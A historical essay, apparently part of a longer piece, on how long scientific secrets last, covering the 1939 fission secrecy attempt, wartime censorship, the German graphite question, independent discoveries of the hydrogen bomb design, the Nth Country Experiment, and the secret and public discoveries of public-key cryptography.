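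Szilard and Walter Zinn had also seen neutrons from fission at Columbia on 3 March. Fermi's team then detected them in a different experiment, using a neutron source borrowed from Szilard. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller wanted to hold the papers back, and Fermi, outnumbered, agreed to ask the journal to delay them. When the French note appeared, Fermi decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was plausible. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold results once the Americans could read French work without sharing their own.

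Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of their department. While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends won over most of the people whose support they needed. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to comply. Physicists would still submit papers to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them.

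The French refused the proposal. They cabled in early April that it was reasonable but came too late, and soon afterwards that they would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Pegram had already decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, Pegram was swayed by the news that a physicist in Illinois knew of the Columbia results. This suggested a leak, but Szilard himself had told the physicist in confidence.

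Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to publish first to attract money for that work. They also doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented secrecy pact whose only visible backers were two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Even if everyone complied, the French expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany. An American press release also made them think the Americans were already publishing, because it wrongly equated the French discovery with one the Carnegie group had announced in February. The Carnegie physicists had seen a harmless side effect of fission.

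An agreement was feasible because so few laboratories were involved, but one refusal was enough to end it. Fermi and the French both believed that physicists everywhere were racing to do the experiment. Weart found only one group besides the French doing anything similar, at Columbia. He may have missed one, since Badash and colleagues quote a February letter in which the head of the Berkeley laboratory says that Alvarez was also looking for neutrons. Even so, Fermi and the French greatly overestimated the competition, much as structural biologists do today, and this gave them a reason to publish at once.

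Within days, the paper of 22 April prompted physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg to write separately to the German authorities about uranium. By the end of the month, officials had met and decided to secure the country's stocks. The paper also led George Thomson to alert the British government. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. The writer C. P. Snow argued later in 1939 that there was no secret, because every large laboratory on earth would get the same results. He was probably right that someone else would soon have counted the neutrons. But if Berkeley had done so and had joined the pact, German physicists would still have had to do the experiment themselves.

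### Why censorship worked in 1940

American journals kept publishing fission papers after the war began. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work and asked the *Physical Review* to hold it. He also used the paper as leverage with the government. In a letter that an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein warned that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. The government was slow to take an interest. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

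In late May Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissile element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. They had not connected their work with the fission problem. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

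Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. He had meanwhile, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of people. The censorship was complete within a few weeks, more than a year after Szilard's first attempt. It covered even the discovery of plutonium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg's group submitted its findings to the *Physical Review*, but they were withheld until after the war (Inference, 2021).

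Much of the difference was the war. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and the director of the Berkeley laboratory told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit's method also removed some of the obstacles of 1939. Physicists no longer had to trust a rival's promise, because the editors controlled what appeared. Authors could expect eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. And Breit did not need foreign laboratories to agree, since those in the warring countries had already gone quiet. (Silence is not a perfect cover: Badash and colleagues report that American physicists had noticed the Germans restricting such articles.)

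By then the basic facts about fission were public. Breit's committee could keep only later discoveries secret, so those best show what secrecy can do.

### Who found what, and how often

Weart published a partial list of the discoveries that led to the bomb. The last column of the table gives the number of groups he names, with the two Columbia teams counted as one because they shared a building, a neutron source and results.

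| Discovery | Date | Finders on Weart's list | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Published* | | | |
| Artificial radioactivity, by two methods | 1934 | Joliot and Irène Curie (France); Fermi (Italy) | 1 for each method |
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann; Frisch; Meitner | 1, in correspondence |
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Two Columbia teams; Joliot's group | 2 |
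| Number of neutrons per fission | March 1939 | The same | 2 |
| Which uranium isotope is responsible | March 1939 | Bohr and John Wheeler (US) | 1 |
| *Unpublished* | | | |
| A reactor is possible, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940 | Szilard; Joliot's group; Werner Heisenberg (Germany); several Soviet groups | At least 4 |
| Carbon is such a material | Spring 1940 | Herbert Anderson and Fermi (US) | 1 |
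| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | Turner (US) | 1 |
| Enough of the rare uranium isotope for a bomb can be isolated | Spring 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (UK) | 1 |

Three of the nine entries list more than one independent group. All three answer questions that any nuclear physicist who knew about fission would have asked in 1939: whether it released neutrons, how many, and whether a reactor could run on them. Several people thought of a chain reaction around the same time. They included a physicist at Columbia, who wrote the idea in his notebook in January 1939, and a colleague of Frisch's, who suggested it in Copenhagen.

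The last two entries led to the bombs dropped on Nagasaki and Hiroshima, and Weart names one source for each. These discoveries required an unexpected connection or the questioning of a common assumption. Szilard admitted that neither he nor Fermi had thought of plutonium. Most physicists believed that nobody could separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235, until Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need far less of it than supposed. Peierls had hesitated to publish a related calculation in 1939, but went ahead because a chain reaction in ordinary uranium seemed so unlikely.

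These two results should not be treated as true singletons, because the list names first finders and was never meant to be complete. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to a new explosive element in a secret report of July 1940, less than two months after Turner's letter. The lag seems to have been much longer for the other result. Heisenberg apparently worked out a proper theory of the bomb only in August 1945, as a prisoner in England, within days of hearing about Hiroshima. He had had more than five years to do it, and the main change that week was that he knew a bomb was possible. The lag for a dangerous idea could therefore be weeks or years, even among physicists of similar ability with the same prewar knowledge.

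### Six discoveries of one formula

Reactor theory provides the clearest case of repeated discovery under secrecy. Physicists use the four-factor formula to estimate whether a reactor will sustain a chain reaction. In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977), Weart counted at least six independent discoveries of the formula across the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and France.

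The six discoveries of the formula are strong evidence that secrecy does little to stop rediscovery when experts are already working on the problem, but weaker evidence about secrets in general. The formula is an elementary part of the theory, and all six discoverers had read the same papers on fission before the censorship began. They also had a strong reason to look for it, because governments were asking whether a reactor would work. A result that needed an unusual idea, or that nobody was looking for, would probably not have been found six times in a few years.

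Weart was more interested in what the groups did with the formula. Most did not use it to guide their work. Only Joliot's group and Fermi's team in Chicago combined it with experiments, and they did so in entirely different ways. He concludes that simultaneous discovery did occur, but that "we need not conclude that the physics developed inevitably in a unique pattern". The six discoveries alone therefore do not show that every country was developing the physics in the same way, or that secrecy could at most change which country got there first.

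This matters for the argument from independent discovery because a group that discovers a result may still be unable to use it. Not all six discoveries of the formula led to a reactor. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, but Germany still had not achieved one when it surrendered in 1945. The Soviet Union, helped by espionage, started its first reactor in 1946. But a group that ignores a formula may still succeed by trial and error, so the figure of two in six is not a success rate.

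### Did secrecy cost Germany a reactor?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Then Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, asked for secrecy, and Fermi gave way.

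In January 1941, in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in large quantities. They concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The German army accepted this conclusion in a February 1942 review, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water, of which they never had enough.

Weart argues, with good reason, that publishing the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously either, and the French and British groups preferred heavy water, so it was not obvious to every competent physicist that carbon would work. Heisenberg had predicted a low figure for carbon in 1939, so an American paper agreeing with him would have given him a good reason to question Bothe's measurement. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for Germany's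 choice of heavy water, and many historians have repeated the story. Reed, for example, calls the measurement an experimental error that turned Germany towards heavy water.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story. They translated thirteen wartime documents and recalculated the measurements with modern data. Bothe's figure for his graphite was roughly 20% too high, mainly because he relied on an inaccurate prewar value that Fermi also used. But the German graphite was too impure to be practical. Bothe had wrongly ruled out the impurity responsible, and Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, detected it within three months. The army's reviewers knew the sample was impure and rejected graphite because they believed nobody could produce anything purer in practice.

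The two programmes were very similar until then. Fermi and Bothe ran the same test on their graphite within two weeks of each other and got the same puzzling result. Szilard and Hanle then suggested similar explanations. An expert at an American graphite company dismissed Szilard's suggestion for much the same reason Bothe had given. Despite the secrecy, each side duplicated the other's work, including some of its mistakes. But secrecy caused trouble inside Germany, where the army circulated reports only to people who needed to know, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly.

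Park and colleagues attribute the eventual difference to materials and priorities. In the winter of 1941–42, American physicists found a manufacturer with an unusually pure raw material. They obtained the highest war priority for their orders, which let them take over the production of a much larger company. Germany was short of this kind of raw material and needed it for steel. After the setbacks of December 1941, the German army would support uranium research only if it promised a use in the foreseeable future. Reed also describes rival German research groups and a serious cut in funding.

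Park and colleagues think that Fermi's secret 1940 value was too low, almost certainly because of experimental error, and the Americans got a higher one when they repeated the measurement in 1942. Fermi's value also did not settle the choice of moderator for those who knew it, since Szilard still thought in February 1941 that other moderators looked more promising.

These objections weaken Weart's case but do not refute it. Few records survive on the raw materials behind German graphite, and in 1947 a manager at the manufacturer, Siemens, claimed that it could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. American companies had also told Szilard that purer graphite was not worth the research, and they changed course only when physicists with government backing insisted. A published American figure might have made the Germans equally insistent in 1940, when the army was still interested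 and a quick victory seemed likely. By early 1942 the shortages would probably have stopped them anyway. Secrecy may have deprived Germany of its best chance to start looking for better graphite, but it probably did not cause most of the delay. Even with the figure from the beginning, the Americans needed more than two and a half years, a lucky find and priority access to an industry to build a reactor.

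## The hydrogen bomb and the limits of a design secret

Physicists everywhere knew about fission before any government tried to hide it. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of secrecy, because the idea that made it work was secret from the start. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The first one tested was more than 500 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Edward Teller had pursued one design since 1942, but in 1950 calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed it was hopeless. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, found an approach that worked. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France each later arrived at an equivalent approach.

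| Country | Decisive idea | First test | Idea: lag behind US | Test: lag behind US | From idea to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 1951 | 1 November 1952 | – | – | 20 months |
| Soviet Union | January to May 1954 | 22 November 1955 | about 3 years | 3 years 1 month | 18–22 months |
| Britain | Reportedly after November 1955 | 15 May 1957 (disputed) | at least 4 years 8 months | 4 years 6 months | at most 18 months |
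| China | November 1965 | 28 December 1966 | 14 years 8 months | 14 years 2 months | 14 months |
| France | April 1967 | 24 August 1968 | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 10 months | 16 months |

The table dates the American idea from a joint report of 9 March 1951, which Hirsch and Mathews (1990) cite in *The H-Bomb*. The Soviet dates come mainly from Wellerstein and Geist (2017), *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*; the Chinese dates from Zhang (2024), *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*; and the French dates from Billaud and Journé (2008), *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*. Britain's date is the least certain. According to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, one of the devices Britain set off in the spring of 1957 was very probably just a large atomic bomb, and the journalists who watched could not have told it from a hydrogen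 bomb.

Many lists put the Soviet Union's first hydrogen bomb in August 1953 instead. That device, which its designers called the "layer cake", used fusion but not the decisive idea, and American experts have often dismissed it as a dead end. It was still 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and, unlike the 80-ton apparatus the Americans had tested nine months before, could be carried by aircraft. Without the secret, the Soviet Union could still build a weapon capable of destroying a city, though for a while it could not build a much more powerful and economical one.

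### Did the Soviet Union find the idea alone?

The earliest trace of the idea in the Soviet archives is a short memo of January 1954 by the physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov. It presents the idea as a way to improve the layer cake, a Soviet invention, and Wellerstein and Geist take this as a sign that the idea grew out of the Soviet programme's own work. They also found that Soviet scientists didn't know, even after developing their bomb, whether American bombs used the same principle. If a spy had delivered the secret, the security services would have had every reason to say so later, when Sakharov became a prominent dissident.

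The doubts start with Sakharov's memoirs. He plainly claimed the first of the three ideas behind the Soviet bombs and credited the second to his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg. But of the "Third Idea", the decisive one, he wrote only that several people had apparently come up with it simultaneously. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, by a historian of science who has written a biography of Sakharov, compares three explanations:

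- German Goncharov, a veteran of Sakharov's group, thought that an old intelligence report had resurfaced in the spring of 1954.
- Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, argued that there was another act of espionage that year.
- The historian himself believes that Sakharov found the idea independently, and that Zel'dovich then recognized it from the old report, which Sakharov had never been allowed to read.

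No documents survive, or none are public, from the months that would show whether Soviet physicists arrived at the hydrogen bomb design independently. Lev Feoktistov, who worked under Zel'dovich, recalled no drawings or data from abroad but thought the idea had appeared too suddenly to be wholly Soviet. He said a few words from a well-placed spy would have been enough to prompt it.

Sakharov's vagueness about who had the idea may be less suspicious than it looks, since a group that has worked on one problem for years can honestly answer "several of us, at about the same time." The Americans could not agree on who had their idea either. *The Teller–Ulam Innovation at 75*, a survey from Los Alamos of what leading participants said about it, finds that opinions vary widely and suggests that five people deserve to have their names on it.

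The old report came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined Los Alamos with the British team and spied for the Soviet Union. He left in June 1946 and confessed in January 1950, so he cannot have passed on the finished idea. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war, argued in a secret 1952 memorandum that Fuchs's information would only have misled the Soviets, because every important point of the 1946 programme had proved wrong. Teller replied that the new idea was a fairly small step from what people knew in 1946. Both positions were politically convenient. If Teller was right, the Soviets might be ahead, and those who had resisted his programme, above all Robert Oppenheimer, were to blame.

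Teller was at least partly right about what Fuchs knew. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) reports a talk by Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, who said he had collected one key element of the later design from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Zel'dovich apparently read the report that spring but missed its importance, and the Soviet programme did not use the idea for nearly six years. The stolen information did little for Soviet scientists until they were working on the problem it helped to solve. The Americans had had the same element since 1946 and took almost five years to see its use.

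Secrets may also have leaked from the Soviet programme to the American one. Arnold Kramish, who worked on intelligence about the Soviet programme, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on Soviet fusion experiments shortly before the breakthrough, and that he believed it had prompted Ulam's idea. This account rests only on Kramish's recollection, but if he was right, even the first discovery was not fully independent.

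The Soviets most likely found the idea largely on their own, although one ingredient had been in a file for years. They may have received a hint in 1954, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

### Fallout as a source of information

Even without spies, a country could learn a good deal about a rival's bomb from its debris, which an explosion in the open air scatters around the world. American scientists analyzed debris from the Soviet test of August 1953 and concluded within weeks that the bomb had not used the American idea. Before the first American hydrogen bomb test, Oppenheimer and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had worried that the Soviets would learn from its debris in the same way, and Bush urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test.

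Hirsch and Mathews argue that the debris from that test may have revealed the secret. Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked out the essential point from the debris, and that he would expect the Soviets to need about three years to do so and then build a bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, thought it very probable that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the American test. But Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether the Soviets made use of the debris. Wellerstein and Geist found that Soviet scientists were uncertain what principle American bombs used, which is evidence against this, since anyone who had learned the secret from American fallout would have known.

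The evidence on Britain is stronger, though second-hand. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the Soviet test of November 1955, samples of which the United States had given them. If so, Britain learned from a rival's test, and its bomb was not an independent discovery. Bethe also said that the French collected fallout less well. Pierre Billaud, who directed their bomb design centre until 1966, regretted that France had never built up the means to do it properly.

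### China and France

Bethe called the Chinese bomb "a puzzle to which I have no solution". Zhang's history, based on Chinese memoirs and biographies, solves much of it. The Soviet Union had promised China a model of an atomic bomb but withdrew the offer in 1959. In December 1960, nearly four years before China's first atomic test, an institute in Beijing set up a small group to study fusion weapons, and the physicist Yu Min joined a month later. A second group started from the Soviet layer cake design, which had reached China by an unknown route, and found after about a year that this approach did not work.

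With special permission, the designers also borrowed the library's foreign newspapers, including every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, and read them all for clues. They found one relevant sentence, which credited the hydrogen bomb to a "brilliant idea" of Teller's but did not say what the idea was. In February 1965 the government set a target of testing a hydrogen bomb in 1968. That autumn more than 50 researchers moved to Shanghai to use a computer there. When a programmer entered a wrong number, the computer calculated a gigantic explosion, and the mistake led Yu Min toward the right idea. He explained it to a colleague on 29 October, and by 5 November calculations had confirmed it.

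Zhang notes one possible leak. By some accounts, the Chinese physicist Qian Sanqiang met Fuchs in East Germany in July 1959, after Fuchs left prison. But the Chinese tried and abandoned the approach that Fuchs might have inspired. China's discovery looks independent on the present evidence, although nearly all of that evidence comes from participants who had a national achievement to celebrate.

France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, four years before China, but tested a hydrogen bomb twenty months after China did. Billaud blames the defence ministry for the delay, because it refused to pay for the research. That changed only in January 1966, when President de Gaulle, furious that China might get there first, demanded a test by 1968. In April 1967 a young engineer named Michel Carayol wrote a brief note containing the decisive idea, but almost nobody took it seriously, not even Billaud.

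Then, in September, the British physicist William Cook, who had directed his country's own hydrogen bomb research, gave the French military attaché in London brief technical information confirming that Carayol had been right. Billaud thinks that without Carayol's note, the French would have had trouble understanding the message and might have suspected a trick. He estimates that the tip saved one or two months. He has an interest in crediting the French, but his estimate is plausible because the programme's research head had put Carayol's design on the list for testing two weeks before the tip.

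### What each account implies for the rediscovery rate

If the Soviet discovery was independent, the first rediscovery took about three years, which implies a rate of roughly one in three per year. If the Soviets got the idea from espionage or fallout, and the British got it from fallout, the first independent discovery was China's, after nearly 15 years, and the rate is about 7% a year. If China's is also discounted, because of Fuchs or the layer cake, the first was Carayol's, and the rate is about 6%.

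These estimates are all rough. A single wait of three years is compatible with an annual rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The lower estimates are also probably too low, because a leak in 1954 would have ended the Soviet search and hidden whatever the Soviets would have found on their own by, say, 1958. Still, even at 7% a year, the chance of rediscovery within twenty years is about three in four. The dispute over Soviet independence therefore matters a great deal for whether such a secret lasts five years, but much less for whether it lasts twenty.

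A constant rate also fails to capture how quickly most of these states found the idea once they made it a priority. The Americans found it 14 months after President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue, the Chinese nine months after their government set its target, and the French 15 months after de Gaulle's outburst. The Soviets took about six years from the expansion of their programme in 1948, but they spent most of that time on two other designs and found the idea within months of giving up on both. These starting points are easy to pick with hindsight, and the Chinese had been thinking about the problem since 1960. Even so, the lag seems to have depended mainly on when a capable state decided it badly wanted the answer.

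### Knowledge of feasibility

After November 1952, any government could be sure that a workable hydrogen bomb design existed. Knowing this could help a government decide whether to keep looking for one, but unlike a leak of the method, it gave no information about how to proceed.

Suppose a team thinks it equally likely that a workable design does or doesn't exist, and that each serious approach has a 30% chance of finding one if it does. After five failures, the team should put the chance that a design exists at only 14%:

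(0.5 × 0.7^5) / (0.5 × 0.7^5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.14

Its government would be sensible to spend the money on something else. A team that has watched a rival's bomb go off stays at 100%, and takes the same five failures to mean that it should try a sixth approach. (The numbers are invented.)

In 1950, the Americans did not know whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, and Bethe wrote that that year's results would have led nearly every scientist to abandon the programme. The Chinese knew it was possible. By mid-1965 they had rejected every model they had tried, but they kept working towards a deadline for a bomb they did not know how to build. Knowing that a bomb was possible also seems to have helped Heisenberg, who made sudden progress after Hiroshima.

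Knowing that a hydrogen bomb is possible isn't enough, however. France knew it throughout the years in which it did almost nothing. Billaud lists what his team had that the Americans of 1948 lacked, including powerful computers and the rough size, weight and yield of American weapons based in Europe, and says that they could infer nothing from these facts. Cook's tip helped in a different way, by confirming one of several candidate designs. Such confirmation is far more useful to a group that has already thought of the right design than to one with no candidates.

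A state can try to keep a weapon's design secret, but it can hardly hide a ten-megaton explosion. If a weapon needs a visible test, the first successful test usually shows others that the weapon is feasible. Someone who works out a dangerous technique only on paper can keep even its existence secret.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might build the bomb next. The laboratory at Livermore therefore set out to learn how far people who knew that an ordinary atomic bomb was feasible could get towards building one with unclassified information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes these people as "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons".

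The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has posted the parts of the records that the government will release. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that its members' reactions would not reveal whether they were close to the answer. Their design had to have a "militarily significant" yield.

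The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years of part-time effort. In April 1967 the physicists submitted their design to a hypothetical test. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran designer there, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the same order as Hiroshima. The physicists had picked a harder type of bomb than they needed, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government in a hurry might choose differently. So three years may overstate the time required.

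In other respects the experiment made the task look easier for amateurs than it usually would be. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quartile of American physics doctorates. Their report mentions possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors removed the details. The three also had twenty years of published research to draw on and, as they wrote, the advantage of "knowing that a bomb could be built".

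The main limitation of the Nth Country Experiment is that nobody built anything. Wellerstein's blog post *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment (2012)* objects that a paper design is nothing compared with producing the nuclear material, shaping the parts and assembling the device without getting killed. An appendix to the physicists' report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and need several hundred staff. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. The experiment is good evidence that the basic design of an atomic bomb was no longer much of a secret by 1967, but very little evidence about who could have made one.

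### Can a weapon be forgotten?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a much bolder claim, that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that they distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. The standard example of tacit knowledge is knowing how to ride a bicycle. If weapons depend on tacit knowledge, then a world that disarmed and let its last designers die without training successors would lose the ability to make them, even if it kept the textbooks.

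*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of the argument, relies mostly on cases where countries took surprisingly long to copy the bomb. Physicists had expected the design work at Los Alamos to be easy, but it took several thousand people. In June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb, yet they still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed at the American laboratories insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines did not replace judgement, which only a few dozen people fully had.

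These comparisons show that a design alone is not enough to build a bomb, but they don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The hydrogen bomb offers a cleaner comparison, because each country already had an atomic weapons laboratory when it got the idea. All five tested a hydrogen bomb less than two years later, and China, which had the least outside help, was among the quickest. Experienced teams evidently learned the new skills fast. This fits the sociologists' view that skill is held by working groups, but it also suggests that one such group, anywhere, could recover much of what had been forgotten.

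The main reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that reinventing the weapon would differ from inventing it, because the rebuilders would know that it could be done and would have a large literature, as Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden did. Frank's talks support both sides. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer, which is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's position. But the design he was presenting was the work of the three, who had learned the subject from a library.

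MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did. This exception is tolerable for disarmament between states, because a state that wants a reliable arsenal needs much more. But a crude device may be enough for a small group that wants to cause very large harm. In that case, the need for tacit knowledge gives the least protection against the greatest danger, and the main remaining obstacle is the nuclear material. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses the idea more modestly. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions, and does not expect it to be sufficient by itself.

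## Cryptographic methods found in secret and again in public

Other countries can detect a hydrogen bomb test, but a government that discovers a new cryptographic method can use it or shelve it without outsiders noticing. Outsiders who later find the same method have often had no hint that it existed. For two methods from the 1970s, enough records exist to date both the secret discovery and the public one. Outsiders discovered public-key cryptography about five years after it was discovered in secret, and differential cryptanalysis at least fourteen years after.

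### What public-key cryptography does

Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, and somebody had to carry it safely from one to the other. This is impractical in a large network. Each pair of subscribers would need its own key, and Hellman (2002) points out in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* that a million subscribers form almost 500 billion possible pairs.

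Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, the science writer Simon Singh compares it to padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key. Anyone can lock a box with one and send it to him, but only he can open it. In the mathematical version, Bob publishes one number for encrypting messages and keeps secret another number for decrypting them.

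This requires a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. Multiplying 15,107 by 34,351 by hand takes a few minutes, but finding the factors from their product, 518,940,557, takes far longer. The best-known public-key system, RSA, relies on this difference. In Hellman's toy version, Bob picks the prime numbers 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 7. To send him the number 2, Alice calculates 2^7 = 128, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 18. Because Bob knows the factors, he can work out a private number, 23, for which 7 × 23 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. He divides 18^23 by 55, and the remainder is 2, Alice's message. An eavesdropper would have to factor 55 to find Bob's private number, which is trivial here but much harder when each prime has a hundred digits.

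### The secret discovery at GCHQ

James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s he believed, like everyone else, that secret communication without a shared secret was impossible. Then he came across a 1944 Bell telephone company report proposing that the recipient of a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the caller and the recipient had agreed on nothing beforehand. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work in a similar way. He proved within a few minutes that it could in theory.

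In January 1970 James Ellis set out his proof in a secret GCHQ report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. The proof used impossibly large look-up tables, and he had not found a practical system. He left that to others because, he said, his number theory was weak. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973, soon after a mathematics degree at Cambridge. His *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November that year, described what is essentially RSA. Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), by his colleague Malcolm Williamson, proposed a different system that relied on raising numbers to secret powers.

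### The public discovery

In the fall of 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, took a course on computer security. He wondered how users could set up new keys over an ordinary connection after someone had stolen the old ones. He first tried to prove it impossible. When he failed, he looked for a way to do it and proposed the idea as a course project, but his professor rejected it. Merkle recounts in *Public-Key Cryptography* that he submitted a paper to a journal in August 1975. An anonymous expert advised against publication because the idea was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking", and the paper took almost three years to appear.

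Whitfield Diffie, who worked with Martin Hellman at Stanford, thought of a public-key system in May 1975. Diffie (1988) recalls in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that he was trying to devise a digital signature nobody could forge, and realized that the same method would remove the need to deliver keys. In May 1976 Hellman found a practical way for two people to agree on a key in public. Both know a number *x* and a large prime *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x*^*a* is divided by *q*, and the other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder for *x*^(*ab*), which an eavesdropper has no known quick way to calculate.

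Their paper "New Directions in Cryptography" reached MIT that autumn. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman took up its challenge to build a full public-key system, and their memo describing RSA is dated 4 April 1977.

| Result | In secret | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages without a shared secret are possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, fall 1974 | Just under 5 years |
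| The same | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie, May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| A system based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| A system based on secret powers | Williamson, January 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | 2 years 4 months |
| The simple key exchange | Williamson, written down August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | None on paper |
| A system based on the "knapsack" problem | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | – |

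*Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) describes exactly the same key exchange as Hellman's, but it is dated three months after Hellman's discovery. Ellis writes that Williamson had thought of the method much earlier. That is plausible, since the 1974 scheme already contained its main element, but no dated document confirms it.

The five-year lag for the idea is more informative than the lags of two to three years for the practical systems. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed only a few months to answer a question that Diffie and Hellman had just published, and Cocks solved the problem in the year he joined GCHQ. People who knew number theory evidently found a method quickly once they had been told what to look for, so most of the delay in public came before anyone asked the question.

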